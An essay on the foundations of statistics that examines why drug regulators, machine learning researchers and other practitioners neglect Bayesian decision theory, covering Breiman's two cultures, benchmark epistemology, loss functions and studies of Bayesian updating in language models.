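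Firms' behavior is also evidence that a lack of training is not the main obstacle. According to Turner and colleagues, drug developers now widely use Bayesian analyses for internal decisions, such as whether to begin a confirmatory trial. A firm would hurt itself by exaggerating its prior in these decisions, so it has little reason to do so. Yet developers mostly switch to frequentist methods when they have to convince a regulator. Lock-in could still explain the switch if firms are following the regulator's habits, but a general shortage of people who can do Bayesian analysis could not.

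Other evidence points to lock-in. Makers of medical devices have the same interest in approval as drug companies, yet the FDA finalized guidance on Bayesian device trials in 2010, about 16 years before its draft guidance for drugs. Montazerhodjat and Lo attribute the wide use of Bayesian methods for devices mainly to support from the FDA's device centre and to priors based on hard evidence. So companies and regulators can use priors despite their opposed interests, although those interests favour priors that both sides can check against data. Skilled staff matter as well. One hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, sponsored 212 of the 640 Bayesian cancer trials that Lopez-Rey and colleagues found.

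The two explanations probably account for different parts of the practice. Opposed interests are a good reason for an error limit that does not depend on the sponsor's opinion, but they do not explain why the limit should be 2.5% for both pancreatic and prostate cancer. In the example above, any limit below 10% would deter a firm from testing a drug it knew to be useless, and that threshold would change with the cost of the trial and the value of the market. Opposed interests also do not prevent a regulator from using its own prior, based for instance on how often similar drugs have failed. The FDA mentions sceptical priors for such cases but says they have not been standard practice. The uniform 2.5% therefore looks more like a convention that persists because everyone already knows it.

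Doctors may choose a more lenient rule when they have less reason to follow that convention, as in the EURO EWING 2012 trial, which compared two chemotherapy regimens already in wide use for a rare bone cancer. In an informal survey, the trial's leading clinicians said they would accept one regimen as standard if there were an 80% chance that it was better. With a vague prior and a single analysis, this amounts to a one-sided Type I error rate of about 20%. The clinicians could accept this rate because neither regimen was a new product awaiting approval, and if the two were equally good, choosing either would do little harm.

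## Machine learning: predictive accuracy and loss functions

Machine learning developed mostly outside statistics departments. Its researchers judged a method by how well it predicted cases it had not been trained on, and they seldom argued about priors or significance levels.

### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent 13 years as a consultant, described nature as a black box that turns inputs x into a response y. Statisticians in the data modeling culture assume a probability model for the inside of the box, estimate its parameters and check the fit. Those in the algorithmic culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any function of x that predicts y well. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and he argued that the second culture's approach was better.

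In the mid-1970s, Breiman tried to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from over 450 weather variables. His team fitted regressions to five years of data and tested them on the next two. The project failed because the final predictor gave too many false alarms. In another project, he had to tell from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes–no questions, was right for 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without.

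By 2001 he preferred random forests. The program grows perhaps 100 decision trees, each from a random resample of the data, and chooses variables at random to consider at each split. It then predicts the answer that most of the trees give.

| Data set | Error of a single tree | Error of a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
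| Handwritten ZIP code digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

These figures are out of date, as is the 5.1% error rate that a specially built neural network achieved on the ZIP code digits. On MNIST, a similar set of handwritten digits, current methods have an error rate of about 0.13%.

Breiman's most discussed example concerned 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died, with 19 measurements on each. Predicting that every patient would survive gave an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes–no outcomes, had an error rate of 17.4%, and a random forest had one of 12.3%. The regression's coefficients indicated that measurements 7 and 11 were important, but a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone would survive. The forest indicated that measurements 12 and 17 were important.

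Breiman concluded that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict, and that an analyst should first find an accurate predictor and then work out why it succeeds. His own figures show this conflict less clearly. Logistic regression on measurement 12 alone had an error rate of 15.7%, lower than with all 19 measurements, so the simpler model was more accurate here. The forest's advantage over the full regression amounts to about eight fewer misclassified patients. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) calls his claims about simplicity generally untrue and recommends interpretable methods for prediction.

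### Cox, Efron and the anniversary debate

David Cox and Bradley Efron replied in the same issue. Cox accepted that a purely empirical approach is better for some tasks, such as forecasting floods a few hours ahead. But he noted that people often want predictions for conditions the data do not cover, for example how the number of cancers in the United States would change if doctors cut the use of X-rays by a tenth. A held-out sample of today's patients cannot test such a prediction, because none of them lived under the new policy.

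Efron objected that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office needs only a program that reads addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys are meant to identify causes. He also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily pick favourable examples or put less effort into tuning the older method.

Breiman agreed with Cox that a simple model combined with subject knowledge is reasonable when data are scarce. He replied to Efron that a model is a poor guide to causes if it predicts only slightly better than assuming everyone survives. This is a good warning against weak models, but accurate prediction does not establish causes either, since a priest's visit to a hospital ward may predict death very well without causing it.

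In 2021 the journal *Observational Studies* published 28 commentaries on Breiman's essay, which the blog post *two cultures* (2024) summarizes. Many were admiring. He and Wang (2021), in *Comments on "Two Cultures"*, credited Breiman with preparing statisticians for the era of data science, and *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper 'Statistical Modeling'* (2021) has a section headed "Breiman was right". But Kass, in *The Two Cultures* (2021), thought that Breiman had mistaken one component of science for the whole.

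Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, thought the division had largely faded because data modelers had adopted the algorithms. They also criticized Breiman's method of measuring a variable's importance by shuffling its values among the patients and seeing how much accuracy fell. If two variables are correlated, shuffling one produces combinations that no real patient has, and the method tends to exaggerate the importance of both. Measurements 12 and 17 were highly correlated, so shuffling alone would not have established Breiman's finding, but it may stand because he also checked that each predicts well on its own.

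Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, suggested on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), that researchers could use a causal model to decide what to estimate and then leave the estimation to a black box. This answers Efron better than Breiman did, but researchers still need a causal model, and they cannot get one from a score on held-out data.

### How held-out scores replaced arguments

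Researchers in machine learning already had a way to settle disputes about prediction. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace it to DARPA, the US military research agency, which had funded many ambitious artificial intelligence projects, few of which succeeded. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. In the late 1980s the agency adopted what became known as the common task framework. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the framework consisted of public training data, competitors who try to predict the same thing, and a referee who scores their prediction rules.

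In a prediction contest, a referee scores the competitors' prediction rules on data withheld from them and needs no view on the foundations of statistics. A Bayesian with an elicited prior, a frequentist, and an engineer who has never thought about probability can all enter, and the lowest error wins. Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes leaderboard climbing as the main way machine learning has advanced. Such contests contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2024, when John Jumper and Demis Hassabis were honoured for models of protein structure that had far outperformed earlier ones in a contest that began in 1994.

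Benchmarks have some theoretical basis. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are sufficient for a test score to estimate a model's error on new cases: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. With 10,000 test cases, the measured error rate of one predictor is within 1.4 percentage points of its true rate with a probability of at least 95%. If 1,000 predictors are fixed in advance, their measured rates are all simultaneously within 2.3 points of their true rates, again with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee is frequentist, so even Bayesians who enter a benchmark competition accept evaluation by a frequentist standard.

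Competitors who see their scores and then try again break the first condition. Suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of guesses for the same 10,000 yes–no test labels, making every guess by coin toss. She reverses all the guesses in any set that scores below 50%, then takes a majority vote of the sets on each label. The result will score about 60% on those labels, although she would still be right only half the time on new cases.

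In practice, overfitting to test data has been less of a problem than theorists feared. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites several studies that found little of it on popular data sets, and one that found no significant overfitting in classification competitions on the website Kaggle. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done best on the old images generally did best on the new ones. Recht and Hardt's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) remarks that researchers would hardly need held-out data if they had a useful theoretical guarantee.

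A benchmark can settle only disputes about things that someone eventually observes. Savage and Armitage disagreed over what a trial shows about a treatment's true effect, which nobody observes, so a benchmark cannot score their answers. Even when outcomes are observed, a prediction contest may leave the scientific question open. In the Fragile Families Challenge, competitors tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and all their models did poorly. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this does not prove such lives unpredictable unless researchers can rule out other explanations, such as too small a sample or missing variables.

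The choice of data set also has little theoretical basis. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *fairness and machine learning*, note that researchers do not collect these data sets to test a specific hypothesis. One proposed remedy for a test set that stays fixed for years is to keep adding cases that current models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress with this method can stall after a few rounds.

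### Empirical risk and Wald's risk

Machine learning kept the word "risk" from decision theory but changed its meaning. The population risk of a predictor f is its average loss on a new case,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where ℓ is the loss and the average runs over the unknown distribution that produces the inputs X and responses Y. Nobody can compute this, so the researcher computes the empirical risk, the average loss on the n cases she has:

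R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Empirical risk minimization means choosing, from some class of predictors, the one with the lowest average loss on the training data (the empirical risk). If the class is too rich, the chosen predictor predicts new cases badly. For example, a program that memorizes every training case has an empirical risk of zero but may be useless for anything else. Researchers therefore restrict the class, penalize complicated predictors or stop training early, and check the result on held-out data.

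Wald defined risk as the average loss over the data a statistician might have received, whereas population risk in machine learning is the average loss of an already trained predictor over new cases.

Wald computed a separate risk for each state of the world, whereas population risk is a single number for whatever distribution produces the cases. To apply his theory to machine learning, we would treat that distribution as the state and the whole training procedure as the decision rule, then ask how well the procedure does on average under each possible distribution and whether it is admissible. Researchers normally report results on a handful of data sets instead. These results show which procedure did better on those data sets, but not under which distributions it would do worse.

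Learning theorists come closer to Wald's approach. From the late 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis derived bounds on the gap between empirical and population risk, and these bounds hold for every distribution. Like the minimax rule, they cover the worst case. For large neural networks, however, the classical bounds are usually too loose to be informative.

Researchers often choose a loss function more for convenience in training than for how well it reflects the consequences of errors. A typical training program improves a network by making small changes to its weights, but a small change usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so the error count doesn't show which changes to make. Suppose a network gives a defective part a probability of 0.40 of being defective, and a small change raises this to 0.45. The part is still misclassified at a cut-off of 0.5, but the log loss,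 which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, falls from 0.92 to 0.80. Researchers therefore train on log loss even when they intend to report the error rate.

### Why log loss rewards honest probabilities

Log loss has a second advantage, which links machine learning to de Finetti. Suppose rain has a true probability p and a forecaster states q. Her expected log loss is

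L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Its slope is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is negative when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and positive when q is above p. The expected loss is therefore lowest when she states the true probability. A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and de Finetti's squared penalty is another example.

If the probability of rain is 0.7, the expected log loss is 0.61 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.69 for 0.5 and 0.76 for 0.9. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who states 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42 but can reduce it to 0.30 by claiming that rain is certain.

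Language models learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, by minimizing log loss over enormous amounts of text. This is the same calculation as Fisher's maximum likelihood, because the total log loss on the training data is minus the logarithm of the likelihood. An engineer may learn to minimize this loss without ever hearing of Fisher or de Finetti.

Under a proper scoring rule, the true probabilities minimize average loss over the population, but a network trains on a finite sample. If it can classify every training case correctly, it can keep lowering its training loss by pushing its probabilities toward 0 and 1. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern image classifiers were often overconfident for similar reasons. They largely corrected the problem by fitting one extra parameter on held-out data, which made the probabilities less extreme.

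### When a miss costs nine times a false alarm

Choosing an action requires losses as well as a probability. Suppose a doctor loses nine units by failing to treat a sick patient and one unit by treating a healthy one. If a patient is sick with probability p, the expected loss is 9p without treatment and 1 − p with it. The doctor should treat when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1.

A classifier built to maximize accuracy uses a cut-off of 0.5, because accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally. Suppose a program correctly gives 100 patients a probability of 0.6 of being sick, 200 a probability of 0.2, and 700 a probability of 0.01.

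| Treat if the probability is above | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients treated | Accuracy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47 | 40 | 91.3% | 463 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 200 | 79.3% | 263 |

The more accurate rule causes much more harm. On a leaderboard that ranks programs by accuracy, it would win.

The same losses change how we should read Breiman's hepatitis example. Predicting that all 155 patients survive is wrong for 32 of them and has a total loss of 288, while predicting that all of them die is wrong for 123 but has a loss of only 123. The forest's error rate of 12.3% amounts to about 19 patients, but it doesn't show how many of those errors were missed deaths and how many were false alarms. If they were all missed deaths, the forest's loss would be 171, and a doctor would do better to treat every patient as being in danger. If they were all false alarms, its loss would be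 19.

Researchers have known for decades how to handle unequal losses, and Charles Elkan set out the calculation for machine learning in 2001. The simplest method is to train a model with a proper scoring rule, publish its probabilities and let each user choose their own cut-off, much as Lindley wanted statisticians to report posteriors. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated near the cut-off. A model may give sensible probabilities around 0.5 and poor ones around 0.1, and measuring its accuracy will not reveal the fault.

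### Bayesian neural networks

In 1997 Breiman wrote that he had never seen a Bayesian method applied to real data in the fields where he consulted, and he asked for a hard problem on which the Bayesian approach clearly did better. Gelman (2021), in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, replied that there were already many such successes in fields from psychometrics to toxicology, and that Breiman had not looked for them. Gelman also regards Bayesian inference as a form of regularized prediction, in which the prior keeps a complicated model from fitting noise. On this view, Bayesian hierarchical models and random forests belong to the same culture.

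A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior over all possible sets of weights and averages its predictions over the posterior, whereas an ordinary network uses a single set. Radford Neal developed the approach in the 1990s using Markov chain Monte Carlo, and in 2003 he and Jianguo Zhang won a prediction competition with a method that relied on it. Their win was close to the evidence Breiman had asked for. But a large network has millions of weights or more, hardly anyone has prior beliefs about any of them, and computing the posterior takes a great deal of computer time.

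Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that an approximate posterior for networks that classify images and text gave worse predictions than ordinary training. They got better predictions from a "cold" posterior, which raises the posterior density to a power 1/T, with T below 1, and so concentrates it on the best-fitting weights. If the model and prior were right, the ordinary posterior (T = 1) should have predicted best on average. Cooling resembles the adjustable weight in loss-based updating, except that it sharpens the prior as well as the likelihood.

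One explanation, from Laurence Aitchison, is that an image may enter a data set only if several people agree on its label. If three people must agree and each would independently choose the label with probability p, the probability of agreement is p³. A model that uses p gives the label too little weight, and a cold posterior partly compensates for this. On this account, the problem is with the likelihood rather than Bayes' theorem.

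In 2021 Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used hundreds of specialized processors to compute the posterior much more accurately. Without any cooling, their Bayesian networks outperformed networks trained in the ordinary way, and they attributed most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. But the same networks did surprisingly badly when the test images differed from the training images, for example by added noise. The cold posterior is therefore weak evidence against coherent updating, and better evidence that a default prior and a convenient likelihood can be poor substitutes for what a person knows.

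### Networks trained on simulated data

A newer method approximates Bayesian prediction without computing a posterior for each data set. The researcher writes a program that draws a problem at random from a prior and simulates data for that problem. A network takes some of the simulated cases and their answers as input and predicts the answers to the others. The researcher trains the network to minimize log loss over millions of such problems.

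The buyer's batches show why this works. Suppose a program simulates 10,000 batches, 8,000 good and 2,000 bad, and trains a network to predict from two parts of each batch the probability that a third is defective. Exactly one of the two parts is defective in about 1,440 good batches and 960 bad ones. The third part is defective in 144 of these good batches and 384 of the bad ones, or 528 of the 2,400. Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, the network's best prediction is 528/2,400 = 0.22. The network can learn this figure without using Bayes' theorem, and the buyer gets the same one from her posterior of 0.6 for a good batch, since 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22.

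TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this idea to tables of data. Its prior is a program that generates random causal relationships between columns and favours simple ones. The first version handled about 1,000 rows. In January 2025 the same group reported in *Nature* that a new version outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. For classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest competing methods tuned for four hours. A version released in November 2025 was built for up to 50,000 rows. In February 2026, Jingang Qu and colleagues reported still better results on standard benchmarks with TabICLv2, which also learns from simulated tables.

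These are the clear wins on hard problems that Breiman asked for, and TabPFN achieved them with an explicit prior. But it is hardly a prior in de Finetti's sense, because it describes what tables of data tend to look like in general, not what anyone believes about the table at hand. Its designers can revise it when benchmark scores are disappointing, and a hospital that uses TabPFN adopts the prior without having seen it.

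### Whether language models update by Bayes' theorem

A large language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that the model is in effect doing Bayesian inference. In their account, the model has been trained on many kinds of text and uses the examples to infer which kind the prompt belongs to.

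In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian, using simple data such as coin tosses, for which order should not matter. They checked for the martingale property, which means that forecasts do not drift on average. Several leading models violated it, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian uncertainty should. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

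Their result seems to count against exchangeability more than against coherence. A language model that gives a probability to each next word also gives one to every sequence of words, and these probabilities satisfy the axioms. But order matters a great deal in most text, so there is little reason to expect a model trained on text to treat a list of coin tosses as exchangeable. A person who expects heads after a long alternation of heads and tails fails the same test, and nobody can make a Dutch book against her for it. The models failed to adopt the judgement that the experimenters thought suitable for coins. When someone asks a model for probabilities, however, its answers may be incoherent, since its training need not make them consistent with one another.

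Later experiments gave mixed results on whether language models update their beliefs in a Bayesian way. Ritwik Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of tosses from biased coins. The models often began with poor priors but revised their forecasts roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2025) gave models the harder task of inferring a traveller's preferences from the flights she chose over several rounds. Most models improved little after the first round, while a Bayesian program kept improving. Models trained further on the program's guesses did much better, and some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of shopping.

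In December 2025, Naman Agarwal, Siddhartha Dalal and Vishal Misra reported training small networks, with the same basic design as language models, on artificial problems for which the exact posterior could be calculated. The networks reproduced it almost perfectly, so this design can learn Bayesian updating when its training problems reward it. The result does not show how closely a large model trained on ordinary text will approximate Bayesian updating on problems unlike those in its training data.

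### How indifferent the field is

Machine learning uses decision theory much more than its lack of interest in foundations suggests. Its researchers compute with a loss function every time they train a network, while few psychologists or drug regulators ever compute with one. Some machine learning researchers also explicitly maximize an expected gain, especially when each trial takes a lot of time or computing power. In Bayesian optimization, a program fits a probability model to the results of the settings it has tried, then tests the next setting with the highest expected improvement or a similar score. DeepMind tuned its Go program AlphaGo this way before the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, and raised its win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 66.5%.

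Machine learning engineers care far less than Savage did about where losses and priors come from. Savage wanted them to express one person's values and beliefs. An engineer usually picks a loss that trains well and a prior or penalty that improves the held-out score. She averages over a posterior if that helps, and uses a cold posterior if that helps more. Because she chooses her method by its score, a proof that it is incoherent would probably not persuade her to give it up.

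This attitude works well when the benchmark's loss matches the user's. The post office loses about as much by misreading a 3 as by misreading an 8, so the lowest error rate is a sensible goal there, but not for the doctor in the example above. Like the 5% significance level, accuracy has become a convention that makes results easy to compare and lets researchers avoid saying how bad each mistake would be.

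## Does neglect by practitioners count against a normative theory?

Psychologists, drug regulators and machine learning engineers have all passed over large parts of the theory of coherent choice. A critic can treat this neglect as evidence that the theory is wrong, even though Savage offered it as a guide to how people should reason and not as an account of how they do. The argument runs as follows:

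1. Competent people with a stake in good results tend to adopt correct norms for their work.
2. Statisticians were competent, had such a stake and knew the theory.
3. Most of them did not adopt it.
4. Their neglect is therefore evidence that the theory is not a correct norm.

The strength of neglect as evidence against a norm depends on a likelihood ratio, the probability of neglect if the norm is incorrect divided by its probability if the norm is correct. Suppose statisticians would neglect an incorrect norm with probability 0.9. If they would neglect a correct one with probability 0.1, the ratio is 9, and someone who began undecided should lower her probability that the norm is correct from 0.5 to 0.1. If they would neglect a correct one with probability 0.6, the ratio is 1.5, and she should lower it only to 0.4. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that neglect is strong evidence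 against a norm only if statisticians rarely neglect correct norms.

### Who judged the theory, and what they could learn

The number of people who ignored the theory matters less if they did not judge it independently. If ten statisticians each rejected it independently, and each rejection favoured the theory being incorrect by 1.5 to 1, together the rejections would favour that conclusion by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. But if all ten use the methods that the same teacher taught them, they count as roughly one judgement.

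Michael Healy, who advised a prominent medical journal, wrote in the printed discussion of Lindley's *The philosophy of statistics* that non-statisticians do most statistical work. Medical students learn the standard tests, and when they later try to publish, they may find that they have to report p-values. Few of them can have weighed Savage's axioms. Lindley thought that even the great majority of statisticians had not examined the theory's assumptions carefully.

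Experts who rejected the theory after examining it provide better evidence against it than practitioners who never examined it. Lecam learned a form of Bayesian theory during five years of discussions with Étienne Halphen, before he studied the classical methods, so his training does not explain why he later rejected it. But Lecam gave his reasons, so a critic who cites him has little need for the argument from neglect. Once we have assessed those reasons, the fact that he rejected the theory adds little.

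Competent people also need feedback to learn which norms are correct. A scientist who tests for an effect may not learn for years whether it was real, and a faulty method can stay in use even after later results reveal its errors. Lindley's example is the gravitational constant. Physicists average repeated measurements and compute a standard error from their scatter, which leaves out any bias the measurements share. According to Lindley, more recent estimates usually fall outside the confidence limits of earlier ones.

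People may also neglect a correct norm because they would gain little from it. Lindley attributed the success of frequentist methods to exchangeability. When a Bayesian and a frequentist both treat the observations as exchangeable, they make nearly the same judgement about the data, and the Bayesian only adds a prior. If their answers are usually similar, few people will bother to switch. Neglect would then count less against the theory, but the theory would also matter less to a working scientist than Lindley believed.

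### Ideal, procedure and description

Neglect by practitioners counts most heavily against the theory when it is taken as a description of good practice. In 1954 Savage hoped that his axioms would justify the usual statistical methods, but he later conceded that they did not.

We can also treat the theory as a procedure: an analyst writes down a prior and a utility function, then maximizes expected utility. If skilled people with enough time and money regularly cannot do this, or get worse results when they try, that is a serious objection to the procedure. Neglect counts least against the theory when we treat it as an ideal, a standard for criticizing choices however people make them.

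Mathematicians accept formal proof as an ideal, with every step following from the axioms by a stated rule of logic, but they seldom write proofs this way. They use ordinary language and skip steps that a trained reader can supply. Nobody takes this as evidence against logic, because formal proofs are long and usually unnecessary. Some mathematicians do write them when a result is hard to check. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a formal, computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, whose earlier proofs relied on calculations too long to check by hand.

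The comparison with mathematicians, who skip the formalities but accept the standard behind them, helps the theory only if statisticians respond to incoherence as mathematicians respond to a gap in a proof. A mathematician who learns that a step does not follow will repair the proof or withdraw it. A frequentist who learns that her p-value depends on when she planned to stop tossing a coin usually keeps it, and may think it ought to depend on her plan. Many frequentists reject coherence as a standard, which is better evidence against the ideal than a failure to write down priors, though its weight depends on their reasons.

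Savage sometimes treated the theory as an ideal. As Giocoli reports, he wanted axioms mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency" and called personal probability an idealization of one's own standards of behaviour. He admitted in 1954 that he often did not know his own mind well enough to rely on an expected loss. In such cases he was willing to choose an act if he was sure it could not lead to a large loss.

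Lecam illustrated the gap between ideal and procedure with a shopkeeper who assigns weights to his goods by comparing them by hand. If no set of weights that add up can fit his comparisons, something is wrong with his judgements. Yet nobody recommends running a shop by weighing goods by hand. Ten thousand peas may feel equally heavy when compared in pairs, yet form two heaps of 5,000 that clearly differ in weight. The shopkeeper can buy a scale, but Lecam saw no comparable check on a person's opinions. He concluded that no theory should be followed, and that a theory "can only suggest certain paths".

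### The cost of thinking

Nobody can be fully coherent, so nobody has a duty to be, according to the principle that "ought implies can". One of Lecam's examples is the probability that a certain digit of π, far beyond any yet computed, is a 7. A sensible person says one tenth, but the axioms, taken strictly, require 0 or 1, because arithmetic already settles the digit.

In 1955 the American economist Herbert Simon proposed a more modest standard for people with limited information and computing power. Under it, they decide what result would satisfy them and take the first option that reaches it. The British statistician I. J. Good kept the rule of maximizing expected utility but counted the time and effort of thinking against the utility. He called this type II rationality, and called the version that ignores time and effort type I.

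Under Good's version, the buyer of machine parts can have good reason to keep an incoherent habit. Suppose she rejects a batch only when both inspected parts are defective, which is the rule for a test at the 5% level. With her original prior and losses, her average loss is 1.72 per batch, and her Bayes procedure would lower it to 1.48. If an analyst charges the equivalent of 60 units to elicit her prior and losses, she recovers this fee only after 250 batches, so she should keep the test if she expects to buy fewer than that.

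But she would have to do the analysis to learn that it saves 0.24 per batch, and deciding how long to think also takes thought. Simon's rule avoids this regress by not requiring her to find the best amount of thinking, although it leaves open which results should satisfy her. Good's version also makes the theory hard to test against practice. Almost any habit looks rational if we assume that changing it takes enough effort, so we can explain neglect this way only if we can measure that effort separately or observe what happens when it falls.

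People who do carry out the procedure can be misled by inputs that are only approximate. Kiefer (1977), in *The Foundations of Statistics Are There Any?*, was astounded by how many practising Bayesians computed a Bayes procedure without examining its risk in each state. Suppose an analyst gives some range of states a probability of 0.1%. Her Bayes procedure has a risk of 50 in that range and 1 elsewhere, while a rival has a risk of 2 in that range and 1.06 elsewhere. The Bayes procedure has the lower average risk, 1.049 against 1.061. If she had put the probability at 0.2%, the rival would have had the lower average, 1.062 against 1.098.

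Hardly anyone knows their own opinion precisely enough to tell 0.1% from 0.2%, so the rival is the safer choice. Kiefer had heard that some Bayesians make such checks, but pointed out that the axioms do not require them. He thought statistics was too complex for any single prescription, and saw results about simple models as suggesting procedures to try on harder problems. A follower of Good could accept the example, since comparing two risks takes less effort than refining a prior to a tenth of a percentage point.

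### Habits and considered judgements

In the method philosophers call reflective equilibrium, practice can count against a principle but doesn't settle whether to reject it. We compare our rules with our judgements about particular cases and revise whichever we are less willing to keep. Nelson Goodman described the method for rules of inference in 1955, and John Rawls later named it. When Savage answered Allais, he gave up one of his choices to keep an axiom. Dawid's theorem on calibration instead made him less confident that coherence applies universally.

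On this view an unexamined habit carries little weight, but a judgement that someone still holds after studying the theory carries more. David Cox defended such a judgement in his reply to Lindley. He was helping to write a report on whether mobile phones endanger health, and there was little direct evidence about people. He wrote that he could elicit his own probability that findings from animals and cells apply to people, but he wanted to know what that probability ought to be. He also thought his number would interest nobody else unless serious evidence supported it. He would choose agreement with the real world over consistency if he had to.

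Peter Armitage gave the example of Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who suspected when they began their first study of smoking and lung cancer that air pollution was the more likely cause. Armitage thought that expressing this hunch as a number and using it in Bayes' theorem would have served no purpose. The serious uncertainties were about other possible causes and bias in the choice of the comparison group, and he thought scientists should deal with these one at a time by argument.

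Lindley answered such resistance by saying that practitioners are mistaken. He called his philosophy "normative, not descriptive" and said it concerned how scientists "would wish to behave if only they knew how". He complained that his critics attacked what they thought happened when people applied the principles, and that only Barnard had tried to refute the arguments for those principles.

Cox's reasons are good for a public report but weaker for a private decision, where a person has to act on some opinion even if the evidence is thin. Lindley is right that a whole profession can neglect a correct norm. But his claim about what scientists would wish is partly a prediction, because it implies that they will adopt coherent methods once they know how. He admitted "I was wrong" about one such prediction, having expected thirty years earlier that statisticians would see the flaws in their methods.

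### Success in economics

If neglect counts against a norm, adoption should count in its favour, and economists adopted Savage's theory almost completely. Giocoli regards this as a historical puzzle. Savage wrote for statisticians, but his plan for their subject failed and Bayesians remained a minority in it. Economists also had alternatives. A 1957 survey by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described several rival rules, each with its own axioms. Yet the standard agent in economic models came to hold a prior, update it by Bayes' theorem and maximize expected utility. In 2009 Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler called the Bayesian approach the "sole claimant to the throne of rationality" in economic theory.

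Economists use the theory for a different purpose. An economist who models a market is describing idealized buyers and sellers, not telling anyone to reason as they do. She specifies their priors herself, so she never has to elicit one. Savage meant the axiom that a person can rank all acts as a rule for checking one's own consistency, and Giocoli thinks economists betray its purpose if they read it as a prediction about real people. An economist may also assume that consumers are perfect Bayesians but use a significance test at the 5% level to test her model.

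Giocoli offers two conjectures about why this happened. One is that economists had gradually come to define rationality as consistency rather than the pursuit of self-interest. They already defined rational preferences this way, and Savage extended the definition to beliefs. The other is that economists met the theory in business schools, where colleagues taught it to future managers. Harvard Business School had unexpectedly assigned Robert Schlaifer, a historian by training, to teach statistics. He read the standard works and decided that they did not address a manager's main problem, how to decide under uncertainty. According to Raiffa, who taught with him, Schlaifer then "invented Bayesian decision theory from scratch".

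Economists may have liked the theory because it made their models rigorous and general. Kiefer thought businessmen liked it because they often have to act at once and it gave them quick recipes. Both explanations could hold even if the theory were not a correct norm. Kiefer doubted that anyone would ever know whether businessmen lost more or less by using it, and he attributed part of its success to other quantitative methods that arrived at the same time. Economists and managers, like statisticians, could not easily see whether the theory improved their decisions, so their adoption of it is weak evidence for the norm, just as statisticians' neglect is weak evidence against it.

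### What changed when computing became cheap

Cheaper computing is the closest thing to a test of these explanations, because it made one part of the theory much easier to apply without making other parts easier.

| Part of the theory | Effect of cheap computing | Use in scientific work |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a posterior | Made it far easier | Now an ordinary option in many fields |
| Eliciting a prior | Helped with the arithmetic but not the questioning | Still rare |
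| Stating losses | Hardly any, since simple cases need no computer | Still rare |

If difficulty were the main obstacle, practitioners should have adopted the part that became easy and continued to neglect the part that stayed hard. The first two rows fit this prediction, but the third does not. To choose between two actions, an analyst needs only the ratio of the two losses, such as the buyer's 2 to 1. A scientist in 1954 could have written down such a ratio with a pencil. Deciding what the ratio should be takes thought, but so does choosing the smallest effect worth detecting, which researchers do whenever they plan the size of a trial.

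Habit could explain why scientists do not state losses, especially where journals or regulators expect the older methods. Fisher's objection could explain it too, since a published result serves readers whose losses differ. We can partly separate the two explanations by looking at people who make decisions for themselves, without such readers. Drug developers widely use Bayesian analyses for internal decisions, and machine learning engineers maximize an expected gain when each trial is expensive. If habit were the whole explanation, we would expect drug developers to have kept the older methods for internal decisions too. Their behaviour suggests that the theory suits a single decision maker better than a public report.

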